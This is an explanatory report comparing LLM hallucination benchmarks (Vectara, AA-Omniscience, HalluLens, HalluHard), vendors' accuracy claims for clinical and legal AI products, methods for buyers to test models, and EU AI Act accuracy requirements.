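A biased judge could explain part of the difference between the rankings. If Vectara's detector wrongly flagged about six more of every 100 faithful summaries from Argon than from GPT-6 Sol, the two models could have the same true hallucination rate. Only human labels for both models' summaries could rule this out. AA-Omniscience's grader would have to misgrade more than half of the relevant answers from one of the models for its bias to matter.

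The better choice depends on how a company will use the model. If a company uses one of the models to summarize articles and to respond to questions that neither model can answer, and the published rates hold for both tasks, GPT-6 Sol would make 56 fewer errors than Argon per 1,000 summaries but 565 more per 1,000 questions. It would make fewer errors overall only if summaries were more than about 91% of the work. This assumes that a flawed summary and a wrong answer are equally harmful, which they may not be.

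### One team, three tasks

Leaderboards differ in judge, date and model settings as well as in task, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task. The HalluLens benchmark removes some of these differences because Bang and colleagues ran the same 13 models on three tasks of their own. The models are from 2024 and are now old.

The first task consists of 5,000 short questions that another model writes from Wikipedia pages. The second has 250 prompts that call for answers of at least a paragraph, and a judge checks each claim in the answers against Wikipedia. The third asks about nearly 10,000 things that don't exist, such as an invented plant species or a made-up bookshop in Hong Kong. The correct response is to decline or say that the thing is unknown.

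The table lists the models by how rarely they accepted the invented things as real. Ranks are in brackets.

| Model | Declined real questions | Right on real questions | Supported claims in long answers | Accepted invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% (3) | 56.9% | 6.9% (1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% (13) | 45.4% | 13.2% (2) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 30.1% (4) | 53.7% | 24.0% (3) |
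| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9% | 18.4% (9) | 52.8% | 29.6% (4) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 19.0% (7) | 57.0% | 36.9% (5) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 17.7% (10) | 65.2% | 39.8% (6) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9% | 18.5% (8) | 48.6% | 40.1% (7) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 39.8% (2) | 52.4% | 40.8% (8) |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2% | 25.6% (5) | 51.6% | 41.0% (9) |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% (1) | 71.0% | 42.3% (10) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9% | 12.7% (12) | 44.5% | 49.4% (11) |
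| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 24.2% (6) | 38.1% | 83.5% (12) |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 17.3% (11) | 39.5% | 86.4% (13) |

GPT-4o knew the most and wrote the most accurate long answers, but came tenth on invented things. Llama 3.1 8B knew the least and came second. The squared differences between the two sets of ranks, from the top row down, are 4, 121, 1, 25, 4, 16, 1, 36, 16, 81, 1, 36 and 4. They add up to 346, so

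$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\times 346}{13\times 168} = 0.05$$

How much a model knew was thus almost unrelated to whether it could spot something made up. The same calculation gives a rho of 0.82 between the "declined" column and the last column, so how often a model declined real questions was a much better predictor.

Llama 3.1 8B is an outlier. Leaving it out raises the first correlation to 0.27 and lowers the second to 0.79, but the second is still much higher. This suggests that models that readily abstain on one task tend to do so on others, and that this tendency is largely separate from how much they know.

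But the 13 models come from only six families, so they aren't 13 independent cases. The same Llama model also judged which responses counted as declining in both tasks, and any quirk in its judgments could raise the 0.82. Some of the restraint may also come from policy. The Gemma models wouldn't discuss any medicines, and the test counted their refusals to discuss the invented ones as successes.

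The other pairs of tasks fall in between. The share of attempted short answers that were wrong has a rho of 0.62 with both the quality of long answers and the acceptance of invented things. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced OpenAI's SimpleQA, left open whether progress on short answers would carry over to long ones. Among these 13 models, accuracy on short questions and the share of supported claims in long answers have a rho of 0.49, which is too weak for one test to replace the other.

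Rankings also depend on which kinds of invented names a test uses. GPT-4o accepted as real 66% of the names that Bang and colleagues made by mixing the names of real species and medicines, but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. Of the 78 pairs of models, 16 swapped order between these two parts of the task, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.59.

In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to abstain when asked about artworks and research papers that didn't exist than about real but obscure ones. This is possibly because the training data contains enough about an obscure paper to prompt a guess, but not enough to get the details right. A benchmark of invented names may therefore miss the questions on which models are most likely to guess.

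### Long conversations with citations

HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half from papers with more than 1,000. Another model plays the user and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers.

The judge, based on GPT-5-mini, extracts cited claims from an answer, searches the web for each source, and reads the full text where it can, including PDFs. It then checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

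One of the paper's examples is a claim that SimpleQA collects questions on "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to the paper that introduced SimpleQA. The cited paper exists, but its criteria require questions whose answers don't change over time, so the claim is wrong. Checking only that the reference is real would not catch the error.

For the first three subjects, the hallucination rate is the share of claims that fail. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions per subject and sampled up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims. For programming, they used all 200 questions and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, function or installation command. The overall rate is the plain average of the four rates, so it mixes shares of claims with shares of whole answers.

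HalluHard's strict judge counts a partly supported claim as unsupported, and it rejected one real article because the citation gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. Two people who checked about 120 claims accepted that reference. The judge matched their shared verdict on 97% of references and 88% of content checks, while the two people matched each other on about 93% of both. HalluHard's high rates therefore include some faults that many readers would overlook.

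The models don't all face the same test after the first turn, because each follow-up depends on the previous answers. A model that makes a bold claim may get a harder question about it. On the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns, partly because models repeated their earlier mistakes. Between 4% and 20% of the wrong references from the first turn of research conversations reappeared later. In programming, rates fell as the conversations narrowed from building something to fixing one function.

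A benchmark that stops after one answer would miss both trends.

### What web search changes

With web search, models score close to the maximum on some tests. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reached 95.1% accuracy on the original SimpleQA, about as high as possible when roughly 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong. Hacks/Hackers report that models do better on the Search part of FACTS than on the Parametric part, but the two parts use different questions, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of search. HalluHard is a better test of that effect because models get the same opening questions with and without search.

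| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

The paper's introduction gives about 30% for both models with search, which is too low for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's four rates average 38.2%, which matches the figure in the paper's full results and in The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*.

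Search cut Opus's average hallucination rate by half and GPT-5.2's by less than a third, which reversed their order. The two models also swap places on every subject, so averaging doesn't explain the reversal. GPT-5.2 does better on law, research and medicine without search, and on programming with it. The legal result is the least certain because the 2.6-point gap with search is within sampling error.

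Two rates went up with search: GPT-5.2's by 2.1 points on legal cases and Opus's by 3.3 points on programming. Both increases are also small enough to be chance, so they suggest that search gave little or no help in these two cases but don't show that it does harm.

In the research results, the share of claims with a bad reference fell with search from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus, which made the two models about equally good at citing real sources. The share of claims that the source didn't support fell more for Opus (from 83.9% to 29.5%) than for GPT-5.2 (from 73.8% to 51.6%).

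Fan and colleagues think the choice of sources explains this difference. Claude cited more encyclopedias, while GPT more often cited research papers, many of which are PDFs that the models can't open from a link. GPT-5.2 may have been describing papers it hadn't fully read.

If so, a model's place in the ranking with search depends partly on how easy its sources are to check. A researcher might prefer a paper to an encyclopedia article even if it led to a few more errors. The judge could also add to the gap, because it works from about 1,500 words of evidence per claim and may overlook a supporting detail in a long paper more often than in a short article.

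For GPT-5.2's legal answers, the reasoning setting mattered more than search. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The search test used medium effort. At high effort without search, GPT-5.2 had a lower rate on legal cases than either model had with search.

The results with search cover only two models and two companies' default search tools. Fan and colleagues left out Gemini with search because their judge couldn't open the links it returned. A model with better search software might rank above both without having more knowledge or giving more careful answers.

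### Separate abilities or noisy tests

One interpretation is that "hallucination" covers several different things, so tests of them shouldn't be expected to agree. Bang and colleagues don't count errors that match the training data as hallucinations. They give the example of a model trained on text up to September 2023 that is asked after the 2024 Paris games where the most recent Summer Olympics were held, and answers Tokyo. Newer information would fix that error, but more caution might not.

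Fan and colleagues make a similar point about tests that supply a document. Whether a model sticks to the text depends partly on how well it follows instructions, so a summarization leaderboard may measure instruction-following as much as the tendency to make things up.

The other reading is that the tests are too noisy to reveal whether the abilities are separate. Detectors miss many hallucinations, settings differ, and the leading models have similar scores. Two noisy tests of the same ability can appear unrelated. The usual formula for this is

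$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the tests' reliabilities, meaning the share of the differences between models that would persist if each test were repeated. The formula is for ordinary correlations, but it is a fair guide for ranks.

If Vectara and AA-Omniscience measured much the same thing, with a true correlation of 0.7, random error couldn't explain why their observed correlation is so low. AA-Omniscience seems to be very reliable. Artificial Analysis published a correlation of 0.991 between its public and private questions, and although that figure is for Net Score, hallucination rates also kept their order when the grader changed. Even an observed correlation of 0.4, the top of its rough interval, would therefore require Vectara's reliability to be only about a third. Vectara uses 7,700 articles and its rates run from about 3% to more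 than 15%, so its random error can't be that large.

Random noise is therefore a poor explanation for the disagreement between those two boards. Consistent error is harder to rule out. If a detector always marked down one model's style, for example, the error would recur in every repeat, and the formula would count it as a real difference between models.

In HalluHard, the rankings of the 15 model settings without search are similar across the four subjects, with a Spearman's rho between 0.72 and 0.96 for any two subjects. Models that hallucinate less about law also tend to hallucinate less in code, although the programming test has no citations and uses a different scoring rule. This looks more like one general ability than several separate ones.

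Much of that agreement comes from the wide range of models, though, which runs from the small GPT-5-nano to the strongest models of early 2026. The lowest correlation, 0.72, is between medicine and programming. Among the six settings with the best average scores, the ranks for those two subjects are:

| Model | Medical guidelines | Programming | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 1 | 4 | 9 |
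| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The squares add up to 38, so rho is 1 − 228/210, or −0.09. Six settings are too few to show that the true correlation is zero, and this pair of subjects agreed least to begin with. But the drop from 0.72 shows how a test can separate strong models from weak ones on every subject and still be little help in identifying which strong model is best at a particular one. If the 19 models in the comparison of Vectara and AA-Omniscience are mostly strong, the same effect may have lowered their correlation.

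The evidence for a separate ability is strongest for abstention. HalluLens found it with one team, one judge and fresh questions, and its short-question results varied by only about one percentage point between runs. A separate ability to abstain also fits the reversal between GPT-6 Sol and Argon. But "ability" may be too strong a word, because how readily a model says "I don't know" depends partly on its developer's choices in training, and a user can change it somewhat with an instruction.

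The evidence is weaker for differences between summaries, long cited answers and short questions. A good test would run the same 20 or so models at fixed settings on all three tasks, with two judges for each task. If the two judges' rankings for the same task agreed much more closely than the rankings for different tasks, the tasks would be measuring different things.

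## Vendors' hallucination claims: a hospital product, legal research tools and model launches

By September 2024, Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' conditions for hospital staff, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. When the new version of Vectara's leaderboard launched a year later, the lowest rate on it was 3.3% of summaries, more than 3,000 times as high. Vectara counts every hallucination, severe or not, so the two figures may not conflict. To compare them, a hospital would need to know what Pieces had counted and how.

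### One severe hallucination in 100,000

At least four major Texas hospitals were sending Pieces their patients' data in real time. The state investigated the company's marketing, and the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement in a press release on September 18, 2024. The state alleged that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. The press release contains no estimate of the true hallucination rate and no account of how investigators reached their conclusion.

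Pieces agreed to disclose correct information about how accurate its products are and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. If it publishes a metric, it must also disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure. The agreement lasts five years, but the state can end it after one. The company denied any wrongdoing and told HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The settlement does not establish whether the advertised rate was right.

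The duty to explain the metric may be more useful to hospitals than a corrected number would have been, because "1 per 100,000" means little without a unit, and the press release doesn't give one. Suppose a hospital produces 500 summaries a day, each with 20 sentences and 300 words. A rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would then mean:

| Unit | Units produced per day | One severe hallucination every |
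|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 500 | 200 days |
| Sentences | 10,000 | 10 days |
| Words | 150,000 | 16 hours |

Someone also has to decide which hallucinations count as "severe". A wrong drug dose presumably does, while a wrong appointment time may not. If one hallucination in 100 is severe, the advertised rate would allow up to one hallucination of any kind per 1,000 units.

A rate this low is also very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check *n* items and find no severe hallucinations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 items with no severe hallucinations. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time reviewer.

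An automatic judge could read that many summaries, but its mistakes would then matter more than the sample size. A judge that missed half the severe hallucinations would halve the reported rate, and most detectors on FaithBench erred in that direction. Counting only the errors doctors report would also understate the rate, since doctors can't report errors they don't notice.

### "Hallucination-free" legal research

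LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its legal research assistant, Lexis+ AI. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, wrote that its assistant "does not make up facts". A Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval-augmented generation reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these products with 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly in advance so that nobody could accuse them of picking ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

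The researchers, most of them at Stanford, graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or was misgrounded, their term for citing a source that doesn't support what the answer says. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. A fourth person, grading only from the written rules, gave the same final label as the original graders on 41 of 48 answers, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.77.

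The rule on misgrounded citations matters because a lawyer can't spot this kind of error by checking that a case exists, and a definition that covers only invented cases wouldn't count it. In one answer, Lexis+ AI stated a rule about vehicle searches from the California case *Arturo D.* and supported it with a real later case that overturned *Arturo D.* When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case that a different judge had decided.

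The table gives the results for each product. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 46% |

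Westlaw's hallucination rate is 16 percentage points above that of Lexis+ AI. The gap is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Ask Practical Law AI's rank depends on whether the rate is calculated over all questions or only over complete answers. It ties for the lowest rate over all questions, but only because it gave so few complete answers, and nearly half of those were wrong or misgrounded.

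Magesh and colleagues suggest that Westlaw did worse partly because it wrote more. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, and one false statement is enough to fail an answer. Length probably explains some of the gap, since if Lexis+ AI had written 350 words with the same error rate per word, its hallucination rate would have risen from 17% to about 26%, roughly halfway to Westlaw's 33%. But length can't be the main reason in general, because Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, at 175 words, and had the highest hallucination rate among complete answers.

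### The wrong Thomson Reuters product

The first version of the study, in May 2024, compared Lexis+ AI, a general research tool, with Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only how-to guides, checklists and articles by its publisher's own lawyers. It didn't include Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, and critics called the comparison unfair. One of them, Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker, asked the Westlaw tool why Justice Ginsburg dissented in the same-sex marriage case *Obergefell*, a false-premise question that Ask Practical Law AI had failed. The Westlaw tool correctly answered that she hadn't dissented.

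Thomson Reuters had contributed to the problem by refusing access to its Westlaw tool. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, said in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the team had asked for the tool three times without success. Thomson Reuters replied in *AI on Trial* that Ask Practical Law AI should decline questions outside its guides, and that the company had offered the right product after seeing the study shortly before publication. Magesh and colleagues say they received access after publication. Thomson Reuters was confident that a new test would go well.

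The new test helped the company on one measure and hurt it on another:

| Comparison with Lexis+ AI | First version: Ask Practical Law AI | Updated version: Westlaw AI-Assisted Research |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | Lexis 65%, Thomson Reuters 18% | Lexis 65%, Thomson Reuters 42% |
| Hallucinated answers | About equal, at 17% | Lexis 17%, Thomson Reuters 33% |

LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, a marketing page based on the study's first version, advertised more than three times as many accurate answers as its rival's product. Lexis+ AI gave about one and a half times as many accurate answers as the Westlaw tool. Yet the headline of LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) was worse for Thomson Reuters than anything in the first round, because Westlaw answered more questions and got many of them wrong.

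The choice of product therefore mattered as much as the choice of judge or denominator often does elsewhere, so a vendor's name alone isn't enough to identify what a test measured.

### What the vendors replied

LexisNexis objected mainly to the researchers' definition of hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawNext that the definition was broader than the company's and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. In the company's slogan, "linked" means the user can click through to the cited document. If the software can't match a citation to the company's database, the citation appears without a link.

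On that reading, a 17% hallucination rate and a "hallucination-free" slogan can both be true, because the vendor promises only that the document behind a link exists. Magesh and colleagues tested whether the answer was right and the document supported it. They point out that a tool could meet the vendor's promise by linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer. They also mention a 2024 report of Lexis+ AI citing cases supposedly decided in 2025, so the product may not always have met even this narrow standard.

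Pfeifer also noted that LexisNexis had released a new version in late April 2024, just after the tests. That is a fair reason not to treat 17% as the current rate, but it doesn't show that the new version's rate was lower.

Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, wrote that the company's own tests found the Westlaw tool about 90% accurate. The company had used hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford figure was lower because the study included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

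The study's own numbers limit how much this can explain. Even if Thomson Reuters considers all 52 false-premise and simple factual questions unrealistic, and Westlaw had got them all wrong, its accuracy on the other 150 would have been only about 57%. But Magesh and colleagues found that the products did best on the false-premise questions, so dropping those would tend to lower their accuracy. Leaving out incomplete answers doesn't close the gap either, since Westlaw was accurate in 56% of the rest.

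The two remaining explanations are that customers' questions may be much easier than the study's, even within general research, and that the company's graders may have accepted answers that Magesh and colleagues would have failed for a misgrounded citation. Thomson Reuters could settle this by publishing its questions and grading rules, which Dahn's post doesn't include. The company supported outside testing in principle and proposed a consortium to develop shared benchmarks.

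Both vendors told customers to check the answers, and a notice on the Westlaw tool's homepage warned of occasional inaccuracies. The word "occasional" fits inaccuracies in 10% of answers reasonably well, but is hard to reconcile with inaccuracies in a third of them.

### Did the order hold?

No later test shows whether Lexis+ AI still beats Westlaw. The products have changed too much for the old ranking to be reliable, and the best public comparison since then does not include either company.

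That comparison is *VLAIR* (2025), by the testing company Vals AI. It tested Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions from large law firms. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%.

The four products scored between 74% and 78%, and a group of lawyers working without AI scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the three legal products averaged 80% when they gave a response, the same as ChatGPT. The legal products scored higher overall largely because their scores for sources were six points higher, which added 2.4 points at a weight of 40%.

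The order of the four products is uncertain. With 200 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 2.8 points, about as large as the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The mix of questions could also have affected the order. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores fell by 14 points on average, but ChatGPT's didn't fall. A test with many more such questions might have put ChatGPT first.

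Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*, LexisNexis opted out of an earlier Vals report, on other legal tasks, in February 2025. A vendor may have good reasons to withdraw, such as an imminent new version. But if low scores make withdrawal more likely, the published results will overstate how well legal AI performs overall and omit the products that buyers most need to be warned about.

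LawNext's *In AI Smackdown, Law Librarians Compare Legal AI Research Platforms* (2025) describes a small side-by-side comparison that included both rivals. Three law librarians tried Lexis+ AI, Westlaw Precision AI and vLex's Vincent AI on three research scenarios. They found all three tools competent, with different strengths and some inconsistencies. Three scenarios are too few to confirm or overturn a 16-point difference in hallucination rates.

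*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the Stanford study, came out a year after the tests and reported the same rates. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis had by then introduced a new assistant, Protégé, and that Thomson Reuters released a new CoCounsel product in August 2025. A firm that uses the 17% and 33% rates to choose a tool today is comparing products from spring 2024.

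### Percentages at a model launch

Claims about new models are often easier to trace than claims about products, because the figure may come from a public leaderboard, but they are just as easy to misread. For example, the press has reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2%". The figure matches AA-Omniscience, where Carbon's hallucination rate at medium reasoning effort rounds to 4%.

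The benchmark calculates this rate using only the questions that a model didn't get fully right, though most readers would probably take it to mean that 4.2% of Carbon's answers are false. The share of false answers also depends on how many questions Carbon got fully right, which the line doesn't include. The table shows what a 4.2% rate would mean at three possible levels of accuracy, ignoring partially correct answers in the last column.

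| Accuracy | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.4% | 14.4% |
| 50% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| 80% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

If Carbon's accuracy is close to the 48% of its sibling Gemini 4 Argon, then the usual misreading of its 4.2% hallucination rate, as the share of its definite answers that are wrong, is nearly correct. For other models the same misreading can be badly wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has a hallucination rate of about 57% on the same benchmark, but only about 13% of its definite answers are wrong. A model with Carbon's 4.2% rate and an accuracy of 20% would get a slightly larger share of its definite answers wrong than Claude Fable 5.2 does.

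The line also omits the task behind the 4.2%, which was answering closed-book questions. Argon's rate on Vectara's summarization leaderboard is much higher, so a low rate on closed-book questions doesn't guarantee faithful summaries.

A laboratory may instead announce that a new model makes, say, a third fewer false claims than the old one. That can be true even if more of the new model's answers contain an error. Suppose that 3% of the old model's claims were false and 2% of the new model's are, and that errors are independent:

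| | Old model | New model, same length | New model, twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| False claims | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Answers with at least one false claim | 26% | 18% | 33% |

In the last column, the share of false claims falls by a third, but the share of answers with an error rises by about a quarter. A user who must correct every answer would be worse off, although one who values the extra material might not be.

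The baseline can also be misleading. A claim that a new model hallucinates less can depend on a reasoning setting that the announcement omits, as GPT-5's two entries on Vectara's old leaderboard showed.

The choice of questions alone can make a model appear to improve. Suppose a laboratory builds its test from conversations in which users reported an error by the old model. If the old model has a 5% chance of error on each of 10,000 questions, it will fail on about 500 of them. Running the same model again on those 500 would produce only about 25 errors, an apparent reduction of 95% with no change to the model. Real errors repeat more often than this, so the effect would be smaller. A fair comparison would still run both models afresh on questions chosen without regard to either model's mistakes.

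Readers can check a vendor's hallucination claim by asking which questions were used, who or what judged the answers, what the denominator was and what the baseline was. Many of these details are missing for the claims in this section.

| Claim | Questions or tasks | Judge | Denominator | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces: severe hallucinations below 1 in 100,000 | Clinical summaries | Not in the state's press release | Not in the state's press release | None |
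| LexisNexis: linked citations 100% hallucination-free | Citations in research answers | The company's own citation check | Linked citations only | Unnamed "other vendors" |
| Thomson Reuters: about 90% accurate | Hundreds of research questions, unpublished | Two lawyers, with a third for disputes | Not stated | None |
| Gemini 4 Carbon: 4.2% | Closed-book questions from AA-Omniscience | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna | Questions not answered fully correctly | None |

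Carbon's row is the most complete because an outside company ran the test and published its method. The press line contained none of that information.

### How a buyer can test

A published rate can help a buyer make a shortlist. To choose from the shortlist, the buyer needs a test on the work the product will actually do:

1. Collect real tasks, and run each product with the prompt, documents, search tools and reasoning setting that staff will use. Include some questions that the documents can't answer.
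2. Before looking at any answers, write down what counts as a hallucination. The rules should cover true but unsupported additions, citations that don't support the claim, refusals and unclear cases.
3. Have two automatic judges from different developers grade every answer.
4. Have people who know the subject label a sample from each product, without knowing which product wrote what. The sample should include answers that the judges passed, because otherwise nobody will find the hallucinations that the judges missed.
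5. Report the lowest and highest rate for each product along with the counts, and compare the products under each judge separately.

Suppose a hospital tests two models by having each summarize the same 400 patient records. For each model, staff check every summary that judge 1 flagged and 100 of those it passed.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that judge 1 flagged | 44 (11%) | 72 (18%) |
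| Summaries that judge 2 flagged | 60 (15%) | 88 (22%) |
| Judge 1's flags that staff confirmed | 33 | 60 |
| Hallucinated summaries among 100 that judge 1 passed | 4 | 6 |
| Estimated hallucination rate | 12% | 20% |

For model A, staff confirmed 33 hallucinated summaries. They also found hallucinations in 4% of the sampled summaries that the judge had passed, which implies about 14 among all 356 it passed. The total is about 47 of 400, or 12%. The same calculation gives 20% for model B.

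The hospital could report a range of 11 to 15% for A and 18 to 22% for B. A is ahead under both judges and in the staff's labels. The estimated gap is eight points, plus or minus about seven if the models' errors are unrelated, so A is probably better, but perhaps not by much. Staff would need to label 316 summaries by hand, which takes about 26 hours at five minutes each.

How many items a buyer needs depends mostly on how small a difference matters. For two models with true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of items per model is approximately

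$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, with independent samples for the two models.

| True hallucination rates | Items per model |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 700 |
| 10% and 12% | about 3,800 |

The Stanford study's 202 questions were enough to distinguish a hallucination rate of 17% from one of 33%, which takes about 110 questions. Distinguishing 17% from 20% would have taken about 2,600.

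Testing both models on the same items can considerably reduce the number of items needed. If models with rates of 10% and 12% both fail on 7% of the items, about 1,600 shared items are enough instead of 3,800 separate ones. An imperfect judge increases the number needed. A judge that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of sound answers would make true rates of 10% and 20% look like 12.5% and 20%, so the buyer would need about 380 items per model instead of 200.

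Few buyers can label thousands of answers by hand, so many will be unable to tell a 10% hallucination rate from a 12% one. They can reasonably treat models that close as tied and choose on price, speed or how easy the errors are to catch. But a company that processes 10,000 documents a month would have about 200 more faulty ones to find at the higher rate, which may justify labeling thousands of answers.

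Keeping the test items and labels is useful because the product may change after the purchase. Magesh and colleagues noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during their study, even though they asked it all their questions within about a month. Rerunning the same items after an update would show whether the rate the buyer relied on still holds.

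## Laws and purchasing rules that rely on accuracy figures

Pieces, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters chose to publish accuracy figures. From December 2027, the European Union will require them from companies that sell AI systems for uses such as hiring, education and credit assessment. In the United States, federal agencies must ask vendors for certain documents before buying a language model. The US consumer protection agency can also act against companies that advertise an accuracy they can't support. None of these rules sets a maximum hallucination rate or names the test a company must use.

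### Accuracy in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act deals with accuracy in a single article, which the European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces. The article covers only high-risk systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, must design them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also declare the accuracy level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods "as appropriate".

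The article gives no number and doesn't mention hallucination. The Act's preamble (*Recital 74*, European Commission) ties the appropriate level of accuracy to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A level appropriate for sorting job applications may therefore be too low for a medical device.

The first of these duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027. This group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. The deadline is August 2, 2028, for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

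A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it hallucinates, but a recruitment tool built on the same model may be. The declared accuracy figure has to describe the tool, so a leaderboard's hallucination rate for the underlying model wouldn't be enough.

### What the technical standards specify

The Act leaves the details to technical documents called harmonised standards, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) sets out what two European standards bodies, CEN and Cenelec, must write. On accuracy, the standards must require providers to select their own metrics, declare them, measure them reliably and show that they work. The request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its provider designed it, so the share of right answers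 is only one possible measure.

Suppose a company sells a tool that summarizes job applications and recommends candidates. It could measure how often recruiters agree with the recommendations, how often the tool extracts the right qualifications, or how often its summaries contain an invented detail. Only the last is a hallucination rate, and neither Article 15 nor the request specifically requires the company to use it. But the request does require the standards to take risks to people's rights into account, which is a good argument for measuring invented details, since an applicant could miss out on a job because of one.

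*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, warned that standards might not be able to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. It recommended general requirements instead, with clear criteria for choosing metrics, thresholds and benchmarks and for documenting the evidence for those choices.

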